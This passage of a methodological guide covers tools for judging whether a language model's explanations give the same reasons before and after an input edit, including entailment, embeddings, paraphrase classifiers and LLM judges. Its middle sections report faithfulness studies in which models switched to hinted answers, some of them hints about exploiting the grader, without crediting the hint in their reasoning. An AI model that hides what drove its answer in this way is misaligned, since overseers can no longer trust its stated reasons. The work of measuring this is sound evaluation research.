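If F comes first, E and G both match it, so all three form one group. If E comes first, the program compares G only with E and puts G in a separate group. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but report that it caused no noticeable problem when they inspected their groups. It is usually clear whether short factual answers like theirs mean the same thing, but this is less often clear for reasons, which can differ by small degrees.

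For a before-and-after comparison, the order in which explanations are grouped should at least be unrelated to the edit. If the program processes all the "before" explanations first, nearly every group will start with one of them, and "after" explanations can join those groups only by matching them. It is safer to pool the two sets, shuffle them, and group them without using the before/after labels. Repeating this with several random orders shows how much each reason's share of the explanations depends on the order.

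*Intent Factored Generation* (2025), a paper on making language models' outputs more varied, uses connected components, so its groups don't depend on the order of the texts. The method compares every pair of texts, links those that the judge accepts as the same, and groups all texts connected by a chain of links. E, F and G form one group in any order because F is linked to both E and G. Since two-way entailment is too strict for long texts, the paper uses a more lenient judge, a language model with task-specific instructions.

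With connected components, a single wrong link merges two groups completely. Suppose that 60 explanations cite income and 30 cite job history, which makes 1,800 pairs with different reasons. If the judge wrongly accepts one in a thousand of these pairs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong link is over 80%. That link puts both reasons in one group, so the method can't detect a change from one to the other. If the judge accepts texts that share one reason, explanations such as C also merge groups without any error, because C links A to D.

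Under greedy grouping, a wrong match usually misplaces only one explanation, but an oddly worded first member can cause many matches to fail and split one reason into several groups. Connected components therefore suit small sets with a strict judge, and greedy grouping suits large sets. A compromise is to add an explanation to a group only if it matches most of the members. This requires more comparisons but makes a single error much less harmful.

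### How the groups compare with human ones

McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini give 100 answers to each of 131 questions that have more than one correct answer, such as a request to name a continent. A human annotator grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers compared these groups with those from two types of automated method. One type used two-way entailment, with either an inference model or GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The other used the distance between embeddings, which are numerical representations of the answers.

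The table below shows two of their measures. Pairwise agreement is the proportion of pairs that the method and the annotator labelled alike, as either same or different. Normalised mutual information runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well one grouping predicts the other. For the embeddings, a distance limit of 0.05 means only texts with a similarity of at least 0.95 count as neighbours.

| Method | Agreement, answers with several meanings | Mutual information, answers with several meanings | Agreement, answers with one meaning |
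|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, inference model | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Entailment, language model | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, distance limit 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Embeddings, automatic limit | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

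Entailment did slightly better than the other methods on most measures. On the Fowlkes–Mallows index, however, embeddings with a limit of 0.075 scored higher than entailment for answers with several meanings (0.87 against 0.84). The small inference model did about as well as the language model and cost less, so McCabe and colleagues used it for the rest of their work.

The embedding results depended heavily on the distance limit. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 cut mutual information from 0.71 to 0.27. Chaining is a likely cause. The clustering method, DBSCAN, links neighbours to neighbours much as connected components do, so a high limit can join explanations with different meanings through a chain of neighbours. Without human labels to help choose the limit, an investigator would not know which row of the table applied.

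The comparison covers one annotator and answers of one or a few words, with no surrounding text. Scores for explanations could well be lower. Even 0.85 would be modest for the rental example. The employer edit raises the rate at which two explanations disagree only from 54% to 63%, and a judge that errs on 15% of pairs could easily obscure that difference.

### Paraphrase classifiers

A paraphrase classifier takes two texts together and outputs the probability that they are paraphrases of each other. Developers train it on pairs that people have labelled. Kuhn and colleagues mention Quora Question Pairs as a standard benchmark, which contains pairs of questions from a question-and-answer website, labelled as duplicates or not. The program counts A and B as the same if the probability is above a threshold such as 0.5. Unlike an inference model, the classifier doesn't need to be run in both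 directions, but its result can depend on which text comes first, so it is sensible to average over both orders.

What such a classifier learns depends on its training pairs. If most pairs with similar words are paraphrases, it can score well by counting shared words. To prevent this, researchers assembled PAWS, a dataset that includes pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings, like "the tenant sued the landlord" and "the landlord sued the tenant". Frias (2026) notes in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that models failed on such pairs until developers trained them on similar ones. A classifier trained on duplicate questions may also do worse on explanations, which are statements and often longer.

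Even a perfect paraphrase classifier would answer a different question from the investigator's. Two texts with the same meaning give the same reason, but two texts that give the same reason often differ in meaning:

| Compared with "The applicant's income is too low for the rent" | Same meaning? | Same reason? |
|---|---|---|
| "The rent is more than the applicant's earnings can support." | yes | yes |
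| "The applicant earns $2,400 a month, too little for the rent." | no | yes |
| "The applicant's income is probably too low for the rent." | no | yes |
| "The applicant's income is high enough, but her job history is too short." | no | no |

A strict classifier would reject the second and third rows and so overstate how many reasons the model gives. A lenient one might accept them, but its training doesn't determine how much difference it should allow. For example, whether "Her debts use up most of her income" gives the same reason as "Her income is too low" depends on whether the investigator wants to distinguish debt from income or count both as a problem of affordability. No general-purpose classifier can settle that, so the investigator has to decide it in advance.

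### Embeddings and cosine thresholds

An embedding model maps each text to a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and its training places texts with related content in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

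The main advantage of embeddings is that they require less computation. An entailment model has to process every pair it compares, whereas an embedding model processes each text once. For 200 explanations, the embedding model runs 200 times, and a computer can then calculate the cosine similarities of all 19,900 pairs almost instantly. But cosine similarity is a matter of degree, so the investigator must choose a threshold above which two explanations count as giving the same reason.

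Many programs use a fixed threshold. Frias lists the defaults of two popular libraries for building applications on language models. LlamaIndex accepts an answer as correct if its cosine with a reference answer is at least 0.8, and LangChain treats documents as redundant at 0.95. But different embedding models use different parts of the scale. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) found that most models gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8 to sentence pairs that people had rated as having almost nothing in common, while the E5 family gave them cosines between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore reject these unrelated pairs with most of the models but accept many of them with E5.

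A relative threshold adapts to the model and the texts. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied which sentences matter in a model's mathematical reasoning by resampling the text from a given sentence onward. They counted the new sentence as different from the original if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was below the median for such pairs, which was 0.8 in their data. This let them set aside resampled sentences that merely repeated the original.

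A median threshold is a flawed way to decide whether two explanations give the same reason, because half of the pairs used to calculate the median must fall below it. If a model cited income every time in slightly different words, the threshold would still label half of the pairs as different. In the rental example, 54% of unedited pairs do disagree, so the median would give roughly the right rate by coincidence.

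The threshold can also be set from the resampling baseline, at the cosine that only 5% of pairs of explanations of the unedited application fall below. A "before" and an "after" explanation then count as different only if they are less alike than 95% of unedited pairs. This keeps the false alarm rate for a single pair at 5%, but it makes the edit very hard to detect. Suppose that pairs with different reasons always have lower cosines than pairs with the same reason, and that every mismatch of reasons produces the same spread of cosines. Since 54% of unedited pairs disagree, the 5% below the threshold are about 9% of the pairs that disagree. After the edit, 63% of pairs disagree, and the same fraction of them falls below the threshold, or 5.8% of all pairs. An investigator would need a huge number of explanations to distinguish 5.8% from 5%. Tests that use all the similarities, without a threshold,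 discard less information.

Bogdan and colleagues also used the 0.8 threshold to check whether a target sentence recurred in a resampled text, which helps with long texts. They found the sentence in the resampled text with the highest cosine similarity to the target, and counted the target as present if that similarity exceeded 0.8. An investigator could estimate the share of explanations that cite low income by using "The applicant's income is too low" as the target. An explanation with several reasons could match several targets, though each match would still depend on the threshold.

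### The dispute over negation

The meaning of an explanation often depends on negation. "Her income is not sufficient" gives a reason for the refusal, while "Her income is sufficient, but her job history is short" rules that reason out. A sameness judge that ignores "not" will mistake one for the other, and several papers find that embeddings largely fail to capture negation.

Cao took pairs of similar and dissimilar sentences, automatically negated one sentence of each pair, and checked whether embedding models placed the original closer to its partner or to its negation. For the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine models placed the negation closer than a near-paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close. Over the whole dataset, when people had rated a pair's similarity above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the partner was closer than the negation in 77.25%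 of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time. Cao concludes that these models treat a sentence and its negation as roughly similar in meaning.

In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues at the database company Redis (2026) adapt a mathematical argument about models that match images with text. They contend that if a single vector per text has to place texts on the same topic close together, no fixed margin of cosine similarity can separate all paraphrases from all small edits that change the meaning. They also trained four embedding models to place such edits farther from the originals. The models got better at separating negations, but improved less clearly on changes in who did what to whom. They also became worse at finding relevant documents, with performance on the main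 measure falling by 8% to 9% for three models and by 40% for the fourth. An investigator who uses the model only to sort explanations can ignore that loss but not the uneven improvement.

In an audit published in August 2026, Frias argues that the usual tests of negation are confounded by word overlap. People typically reverse a statement by adding or changing a word, but restate it by replacing most of the words. "The applicant's income is sufficient" shares five of six distinct words with "The applicant's income is not sufficient", but only one of eleven with "She earns enough to cover the rent". Natural reversals and natural paraphrases therefore differ in word overlap as well as meaning, and a low score on a test that compares them could come from either difference.

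To separate the effect of the decision from that of word overlap, Frias built 80 pairs, 20 for each combination of same or opposite decision and high or low overlap. He tested nine configurations of seven embedding models on two tasks. The score was the probability that a random pair with the same decision had a higher cosine than a random pair with opposite decisions, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the opposite pairs always had the higher cosine. When he compared only high-overlap reversals with low-overlap agreements, as a naive test does, the score was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases and at most 0.04 in the others. When he held overlap constant, the same configurations scored between 0.44 and 0.815. In a direct comparison of complete reversals with paraphrases at the same high overlap, the two strongest models scored between 0.79 and 0.90.

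So the better embeddings do reflect a reversal. Cao's own proposal also supports this, because giving more weight to some of the numbers in each vector made the models considerably more sensitive to negation without retraining them. Cao's comparison did not control for word overlap, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to negation itself. Frias's evidence is also limited, because each combination had only ten pairs per task, one person labelled them, and only eight of the 18 matched comparisons were clearly above chance. The configuration used in the commercial system he audited stayed near chance even when word overlap was held constant.

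Even so, Frias agrees with the critics of embeddings that a fixed cosine threshold is unreliable. The best threshold for pairs with high overlap typically differed by 0.26 from the best one for pairs with low overlap, so no single threshold suits both. At five thresholds in actual use, the median accuracy, averaged over same and opposite pairs, was 0.525, barely above chance, and the highest was 0.70. The audited system, which was supposed to flag rewritten instructions that had changed in meaning, missed all 56 harmful changes. One of them, from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", had a cosine of 0.96. Naive tests underestimate what embeddings contain, but wording and meaning are entangled in real texts just as they are in those tests, so a fixed threshold fails on real texts too.

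Changes of reason cause the same problem as negation. A and D give different reasons but share four of their eleven distinct words, a larger proportion than A and B, which give the same reason and share four of thirteen. Explanations from one model tend to follow a template, so those with different reasons may differ in only a few words. Removing a stock opening such as "The application was refused because" before computing the embeddings would reduce this overlap.

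Frias also tried to improve on the cosine. He fitted a formula that combined it with word overlap to his 80 pairs, then tested the formula on two other sets of texts. Its accuracy was 0.75 on the first set but only 0.533 on the second, which was written in a separate session without access to his other texts. An inference model in place of the cosine scored 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.71. Entailment is therefore not guaranteed to solve the problem either, at least for short instructions. An investigator who tunes any of these tools on hand-labelled explanations should test it on other explanations, preferably from a different application and a different model.

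### Same fact, same reason

Hoche and colleagues, writing in September 2026, think such failures have a common cause. Researchers want to know whether two answers state the same fact in response to the same question, which the paper calls factual equivalence, but they borrow tools that measure topical similarity or strict logical entailment. In 1,000 pairs where only the key fact had changed, as from Paris to Madrid, a general-purpose embedding model gave an average cosine of 0.91. That number means little without the cosine for true paraphrases, and the pairs shared nearly all their words.

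Their remedy is an embedding model that takes the question as input along with each answer. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B and had another language model mark them as correct or incorrect. They then trained the embedding model until two correct answers to a question had a cosine similarity at least 0.2 higher than a correct and an incorrect answer did. The incorrect answers were on the same topic and often had similar phrasing, so the model had to separate them from the correct ones by their factual content. Using the model in existing methods for detecting unreliable answers improved performance in 120 of 126 settings. The best version reached an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score measures how well a method identifies wrong answers, so it is indirect evidence about sameness.

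The idea applies to explanations better than the trained model does. Whether two explanations give the same reason also depends on a question, in this case why the model refused the application, and a tool that takes the question into account can in principle ignore irrelevant details. But the training assumes that all correct answers to a question state the same fact. This is false when a decision has several sufficient reasons, as with the family whose assets and home each disqualified it from public housing. Training on such cases would teach the tool to treat two different reasons as similar because both are correct. A version for explanations would need labels for which reason each text gives, and an investigator with enough of those labels might not need the tool.

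### Choosing a tool

Of the tools described here, one-way entailment against a fixed list of reasons is the most natural choice for estimating reason shares, because it allows several reasons per explanation and ignores added details. It also suits checking whether a particular factor has appeared as a reason, because it can distinguish a reason from a mere mention, which string matching cannot do. For example, "The applicant, who works for a start-up, earns too little" mentions the employer but does not entail that the model refused the application because of the employer.

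Two-way entailment with greedy grouping is more useful when nobody knows which reasons the model gives. It works best on single-sentence explanations, or on longer ones split into sentences, and the resulting groups can supply the fixed list. Paraphrase classifiers are too strict for comparing reasons, but they are well suited to cases where the whole meaning must stay the same. For example, an investigator who rewords the rental application as a control edit could use one to check that no facts changed.

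Embeddings are best for work that needs no threshold. They can sort hundreds of explanations so that a person reads similar ones together, and they can serve as input to a statistical test for any difference between the two sets, whether in wording or in reasons. The small models in this section are least dependable on explanations that weigh several considerations over a paragraph or mention a factor only to dismiss it. A human reader, or a large language model given a written definition of each reason, is a better judge of those.

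## Using a language model to judge whether the reason is the same

A large language model can judge whether two explanations give the same reason. Its advantage over an entailment model, which applies one fixed relation to every pair of texts, is that it accepts written instructions about what counts as the same reason. The instructions can specify, for example, that debt counts as a matter of income, or that a factor is not a reason if the text mentions it only to dismiss it. However, different instructions can produce different results, and the judge makes mistakes, some of which look just like an effect of the edit.

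### Comparing pairs or labelling each explanation

There are two ways to use a language model as a judge. In a pair design, the judge receives two explanations and answers whether they give the same reason. In a label design, it receives one explanation and a list of possible reasons, and marks every reason the explanation gives.

A pair design needs no list of reasons, so it can detect a reason that nobody expected. But "the same reason" is ambiguous when an explanation gives several. The judge could require the same set of reasons, the same main reason, or just one reason in common. In the earlier refusal example, half the explanations cited income alone before the edit and half cited both income and job history, while all of them cited both after it. If one shared reason is enough, every pair agrees and the comparison misses the change. If the sets must match, two "before" explanations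 agree 50% of the time, and so do a "before" and an "after" explanation, so the change shows up only in pairs of "after" explanations, which always agree. A label design shows the change directly, as a rise in the share of explanations citing job history.

The pair design also costs more. A set of n explanations contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the set roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, whereas the number of labelling calls only doubles:

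| Explanations, both sides together | Calls to label each one | Calls to compare every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 |
| 200 | 200 | 19,900 |
| 800 | 800 | 319,600 |

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge 10,276 texts, or about half a cent each. At that price per call, labelling 200 explanations costs about $1 and comparing every pair of them costs about $95. Comparing only a random sample of the pairs costs less but gives a noisier result.

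The label design depends on a good list of labels, which a language model can help draft. Desai and colleagues studied which features of a text models cite as signs of a human or an AI author. They had GPT-6.1 Sol extract features from explanations about 2,432 documents and merge them into a list of 132 features for ideas and another of 119 for prose. Each piece of evidence in the explanations then received one feature or none. One label per piece was enough because the original prompt had made the models number their observations. An explanation of a refused application is usually running text, so the judge must be allowed to give it several labels.

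A rental application needs far fewer than 132 reasons. A long list can reveal a shift from "income too low" to "income too irregular", which a shorter list would combine under one heading. But the judge is also more likely to confuse closely related labels, so each reason needs a written definition that settles how to label borderline cases such as debt.

The list also needs an "other" label, or the judge may put an unlisted reason in the nearest category. If "other" rises from 10% of explanations before the edit to 25% after it, a reason missing from the list has probably become more common, and the investigator should read those explanations to identify it. After adding a reason to the list, the investigator has to relabel the explanations from before and after the edit. A separate label for "no reason given" keeps statements such as "The application does not meet our criteria" out of the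 "other" category.

### Matching the points before the reasons

Two explanations can cite the same fact for different reasons. A short job history might count against an applicant in one explanation because her income could stop, and in another because she might soon move away for a new job. Desai and colleagues built a judge that compares the facts and the reasons separately. They used it to compare different models' explanations of who had written a document. Each explanation listed pieces of evidence, each with a quotation, a judgment of whether it pointed to a person or an AI, and a justification for that judgment.

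The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, compared the explanations in two calls. In the first, it received the evidence without the justifications, the direction each piece pointed, or the verdicts. It grouped pieces from the two explanations that made the same point, even if they quoted different passages, and left the rest unmatched. In the second, it received the justifications and directions for each group and decided whether both explanations relied on the same property of the evidence. Because the first call hid the conclusions, how the judge matched points could not depend on whether the two models agreed.

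Let G be the number of groups, and let U_A and U_B be the numbers of unmatched pieces in explanations A and B. The overlap in points is then

2G / (2G + U_A + U_B)

With four groups and three unmatched pieces, for example, the overlap is 8/11, or 0.73. Agreement in interpretation is the share of groups in which all the pieces point in the same direction and rest on the same property. For deciding factors, Desai and colleagues used a similar overlap measure, restricted to the points that each explanation named as decisive. These are the averages for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol over 2,854 documents:

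| Level of comparison | Explanations about ideas | Explanations about prose |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Points made | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Interpretation of shared points | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Deciding factors | 0.56 | 0.63 |

For ideas, agreement between the same two sets of explanations is 0.85 at one level and 0.56 at another. If an investigator asks a judge whether two explanations "agree" without specifying a level, the judge has to choose one.

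### Mentioned or relied on

When the question is whether the edited detail has become a reason, the instructions must distinguish mentioning it from relying on it. Suppose that an edit changes the employer in the rental application from a hospital to a start-up, and that the explanations then include these:

| Explanation | Share | Mentions the employer | Relies on it explicitly | Relies on it at least by implication |
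|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She works for a start-up, and her income is too low." | 0.30 | yes | no | no |
| "Her employer, a start-up, is no concern, but her income is too low." | 0.05 | yes | no | no |
| "A start-up may not be able to keep paying her." | 0.05 | yes | yes | yes |
| "Her income may not last." | 0.10 | no | no | yes |
| Explanations unrelated to the employer | 0.50 | no | no | no |

The share of explanations that involve the employer is 40%, 5% or 15%, depending on which column the judge's instructions describe. Even the last column is debatable, since an income might end for reasons unrelated to the employer.

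Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, give an example of instructions for judging explicit reliance. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and collected the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. A judge then decided whether the model's written reasoning made clear that the hint had influenced the answer. Under the instructions, a text counts if it picks B because the professor suggested it, but not if it mentions the suggestion and claims the model would have picked B anyway. The judge also had to copy up to three passages as evidence before it answered. Requiring this evidence is worth imitating because a program can check that the passages occur in the text, and a person can review the decision quickly.

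Young shows how far apart different classifiers can be. The texts come from a companion study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), in which 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer, and Young applied three classifiers to the reasoning in all of them:

- A search for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", found that 74.4% of the texts acknowledged the hint.
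- The same search, followed by a majority vote of three language models on the texts without a match, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The range is 12.9 percentage points on identical texts. In a typical disagreement, a model mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and says it also arrives at B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet classifies the professor's view as incidental.

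To measure how closely two classifiers agree on individual texts, Young uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of texts on which they agree, and p_e is the proportion expected if each kept its rate of "yes" but assigned labels independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The word search with the vote agreed with Sonnet on 73.1% of the texts. Their "yes" rates were 82.6% and 69.7%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.826 × 0.697 + 0.174 × 0.303 = 0.63, and kappa is only about 0.28.

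The disagreement depends heavily on the type of hint:

| Type of hint | Search and vote | Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's suggestion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| A way to exploit the grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

The choice of classifier can therefore reverse a conclusion. *Lie to Me* reports that models are especially reluctant to acknowledge another person's suggestion, citing the 53.9% measured with Sonnet. But according to the search and vote, models acknowledge suggestions more often than any other hint. The two classifiers can also produce similar overall rates while disagreeing about many individual texts. For hints about the grader, their rates differ by only 2.9 points, but they disagree on 543 of the 2,829 texts.

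Young attributes the gaps mainly to the difference between mention and reliance. That fits the results for suggestions, where 883 texts passed only the search and vote, and just two passed only Sonnet. But it cannot be the whole explanation. A text that relies on a hint must refer to it somehow, so if the criterion were the only difference, Sonnet would never accept a text that the search and vote rejected. It did so 722 times, in about a quarter of all disagreements. Some of these texts refer to the hint indirectly, for example by mentioning an "expected format", which the search missed and Sonnet took as an allusion to the metadata. Others may be errors, and without human labels it is impossible to tell how many. The classifiers also use different methods and different models, so the study does not isolate the effect of the instructions. (There is a puzzle in the figures for the word search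 too. Its rates for the separate types of hint average about 82%, not 74.4%. The 12.9-point range does not depend on them.)

An experiment by Desai and colleagues better isolates the effect of the instructions, though the task was to judge authorship. They had GPT-6.1 Sol judge roughly 5,500 documents, first with a bare question and then with definitions of "ideas" and "prose" added. The definitions raised its accuracy on ideas from 85.0% to 92.0% and halved the rate at which it attributed human ideas to an AI, from 22.9% to 11.3%. Its accuracy on prose hardly changed (88.3% to 88.8%). The meaning of "prose" is fairly obvious without a definition, but the meaning of "ideas" is much less so, and "reason" seems closer to "ideas" in this respect.

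### Checking the judge against people

Since instructions do not guarantee that a judge follows them, Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 texts by hand and compared their labels with those of their judge, gpt-oss-20b. The judge was right about 80% of them. That sounds respectable, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. Precision is the proportion of the judge's "yes" labels that are correct, and recall is the proportion of true cases that the judge finds. These rates imply the following counts:

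| | Text credits the hint | Text does not credit the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Judge answers "yes" | 5 | 9 |
| Judge answers "no" | 11 | 75 |

Only 16 of the 100 texts credited the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right 84 times. Kappa between the language model judge and the human labels is about 0.22. For a factor that few explanations mention, such as the applicant's employer, accuracy alone is a nearly useless measure of how well a judge performs.

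The judge's errors largely cancel in the total, however, so it answered "yes" for 14% of the texts, close to the true 16%. Zaman and Srivastava also tried a judge based on GPT-4o, which reached 87% accuracy and 80% precision. By the same arithmetic, it gave only five "yes" labels, four of them correct, so it put the share at 5%, a worse estimate than gpt-oss-20b's despite its higher accuracy. That does not make gpt-oss-20b a good choice, because its errors may not cancel on another set of texts with a different share.

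False positives matter more when one "yes" among many texts decides the result. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many texts for each question and estimated how often at least one of k texts credited the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's suggestion, the estimate was close to 0.9 at k = 16. But if a judge wrongly accepts 9 of 84 texts and its errors are independent, it has an 84% chance of marking at least one "yes" among 16 texts that never credit the hint. The real errors can't be spread that evenly, since the estimate stayed below 0.5 for two other models and barely rose with k for other kinds of hint. Still, an investigator who wants to know whether any explanation has started to cite the employer should read every text that the judge marks "yes".

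Desai and colleagues had two people audit their two-stage judge, one on 32 documents and the other on 24. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance. The judge agreed with the two people at 0.96 and 0.94 on whether the pieces of evidence in a group made the same point about ideas. Agreement on whether the pieces gave the same reason was lower, at 0.77 and 0.84, but the two people agreed with each other at only 0.83. By this measure, the judge was about as good as a second person, and reasons were harder to assess than points for both the people and the judge.

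AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and tends to be much higher when one label is far more common. For example, the 73.1% agreement between Young's classifiers gives a kappa of 0.28 but an AC1 of about 0.58. The two people also saw the judge's groups before they answered, so they were reviewing its work rather than grouping the evidence themselves. The judge agreed with each person (0.93 and 0.82) more than the two people agreed with each other (0.69) on whether unmatched pieces about ideas really had no match. The judge may have been more reliable than either person, or its proposals may have influenced both. To avoid this ambiguity, people who check the rental explanations should label them before they see the judge's labels.

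### Rerunning and rewording the judge's prompt

A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same input. When Desai and colleagues ran the same authorship prompt twice on 190 documents, Claude Opus 5.5 changed three of its verdicts about ideas (98% agreement) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 11 (94%). Rewording the prompt can change more verdicts.

To compare disagreement between reruns with disagreement between prompt wordings, an investigator has to measure both on the same scale. Suppose identical reruns of a judge with two possible labels agree on 95% of texts, and a reworded prompt agrees with the original at a kappa of 0.70. If the two labels are equally common, that kappa corresponds to 85% raw agreement, well below the figure for reruns. If one label accounts for 90% of the texts, the same kappa corresponds to about 95% raw agreement, roughly equal to the figure for reruns.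 Reporting kappa for both comparisons avoids this problem.

In the rental application, noise between reruns of the judge is mostly random, and a majority vote over several runs can reduce it. But a new wording of the prompt can shift many labels in the same direction, for example by making the judge accept vaguer references to income. If it raises the income share by five points both before and after the edit, the difference between the two shares stays the same. If borderline explanations are more common after the edit, however, the new wording changes the measured effect. It is sensible to run the comparison with two or three reasonable wordings and report the range, much as Young recommends using at least two classifiers. All explanations, before and after the edit, must go through the same prompts and the same version of the judge.

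### How errors shrink a change

The effect of the judge's errors on a comparison is easy to calculate if the errors are equally common on both sides. Let s be the probability that the judge answers "same" for two explanations that really give the same reason, and f the probability that it answers "same" for two that don't. If a proportion A of pairs truly agree, the measured agreement is

sA + f(1 − A) = f + (s − f)A

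When two sets of pairs have true agreement A₁ and A₂, the term f cancels in the difference, and the measured gap is

(s − f)(A₁ − A₂)

A perfect judge (s = 1, f = 0) leaves the gap unchanged, and any other judge shrinks it. In the rental example, two explanations of the unedited application agree with probability 0.46, while an explanation of the unedited application and one of the edited application agree with probability 0.37, a gap of 0.09. With a judge that has s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the measured probabilities would be 0.522 and 0.459, a gap of 0.063.

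The same formula applies to labels, with s as the probability that the judge marks a reason that is present and f as the probability that it marks one that is absent. If s is 0.9 and f is 0.2 for low income, the fall in its share from 0.6 to 0.3 appears as a fall from 0.62 to 0.41. The measured fall is 21 points instead of 30, but it is still much easier to detect than the 6.3 points in the pair design.

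For Zaman and Srivastava's gpt-oss-20b judge, s is 5/16 and f is 9/84, so s − f is about 0.21. If the share of texts that credit a hint rose by ten percentage points, this judge would register a rise of about two. For the judge based on GPT-4o, the factor is 0.24, hardly better, because it also missed most of the true cases. (With only 16 true cases in the sample, both factors are rough.)

An investigator who has estimated s and f from hand-labelled explanations can reverse the formula and estimate the true share as (m − f)/(s − f), where m is the measured share. The measured 0.41 then gives 0.3. This correction doesn't recover the lost precision, because dividing by s − f, here 0.21, multiplies the random noise in the measured share by almost five, and errors in the estimates of s and f add more.

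### How errors create a change

Shrinkage can hide a real change but can't produce a false one. A false change can appear when the judge's error rates differ between pairs from the same side of the edit and pairs from opposite sides. Suppose that the edit leaves the reasons unchanged, but that explanations often repeat the employer's description, so that "her pay at the hospital is too low" becomes "her pay at the start-up is too low". Two explanations from the same side then share a word that explanations from opposite sides do not. If this lowers s from 0.9 for pairs from the same side to 0.8 for pairs from opposite sides, with f still at 0.2, the measured agreement is 0.522 within a side and 0.476 across the edit. The judge's errors cause the entire gap of 0.046, which is nearly three-quarters of the 0.063 gap measured with the same judge for a real swap of the two main reasons.

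Labels can have the same problem. A judge that associates start-ups with risk might assign the label "insecure job" to explanations that only mention the start-up in passing. If half of the explanations after the edit mention it, and the judge mislabels one in ten of those, the share labelled "insecure job" rises by up to five percentage points even though no reason has changed. Taking more samples makes this false increase look more statistically significant.

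The first protection is to hide which side each explanation came from. As with grouping, the investigator pools and shuffles the explanations, and also removes file names, dates and anything else that could identify the side. Because the application contains the edited detail, the judge should not receive it unless an explanation can't be understood without it.

The text of an explanation can still reveal which version of the input it came from, so the investigator should also mask the edited words, replacing both "hospital" and "start-up" with "[employer]". A simple replacement misses indirect references, such as "a young company", so someone has to look for those too. Masking can also obscure a reason. "A start-up may not be able to keep paying her" becomes "[employer] may not be able to keep paying her", which still gives the employer as a reason, but "She works for a start-up" loses its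 meaning if the model intended it as an objection. It is therefore best to run the judge on both the masked and unmasked texts. If the judge finds a change only in the unmasked texts, the investigator needs to read some of them to find out whether it reacted to the word or to a reason that depends on it.

In a pair design, the order of the two texts may influence the judge. Young notes that yes-or-no decisions about one text are less prone to position and length biases than comparisons of two texts. The investigator can randomise the order within each pair, or run each pair in both orders and keep only the answers that agree. Pairs from within each side should be shuffled together with pairs from across the edit. The within-side pairs supply the baseline, and mixing them in ensures that a judge which tends to answer "different" does so for all kinds of pairs. In a label design, the order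 of the reasons on the list needs shuffling instead.

Finally, a person should label a random sample of explanations by hand, without knowing the judge's answers or whether each explanation came from before or after the edit, and calculate s and f separately for "before" and "after". An overall accuracy figure would not show, for example, that the judge recognises low income in 90% of the explanations that cite it before the edit but only 75% after it. With f at 0.2 and a constant true income share of 0.6, that difference alone would lower the measured share from 0.62 to 0.53.

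## Testing whether two sets of explanations differ

A sameness judge assigns labels to each explanation or a verdict to each pair. These vary from sample to sample even if the judge is perfect, so the investigator next runs a two-sample test. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the edit had no effect. Different tests measure different kinds of difference, so two tests can give different results on the same explanations without either being wrong.

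### Counting reasons

Suppose that the investigator samples 100 explanations of each version of the rental application, that each explanation gives one reason, and that the counts happen to match the true shares:

| | Low income | Short job history | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| After the edit | 30 | 60 | 10 |

A chi-squared test compares these counts with the counts to expect if the edit had no effect. Of the 200 explanations, 90 cite income, so about 45 should then fall on each side. The same goes for job history, and each side should have 10 explanations with another reason. The test statistic adds up the discrepancies over all six cells, where O is the observed count and E the expected one:

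χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

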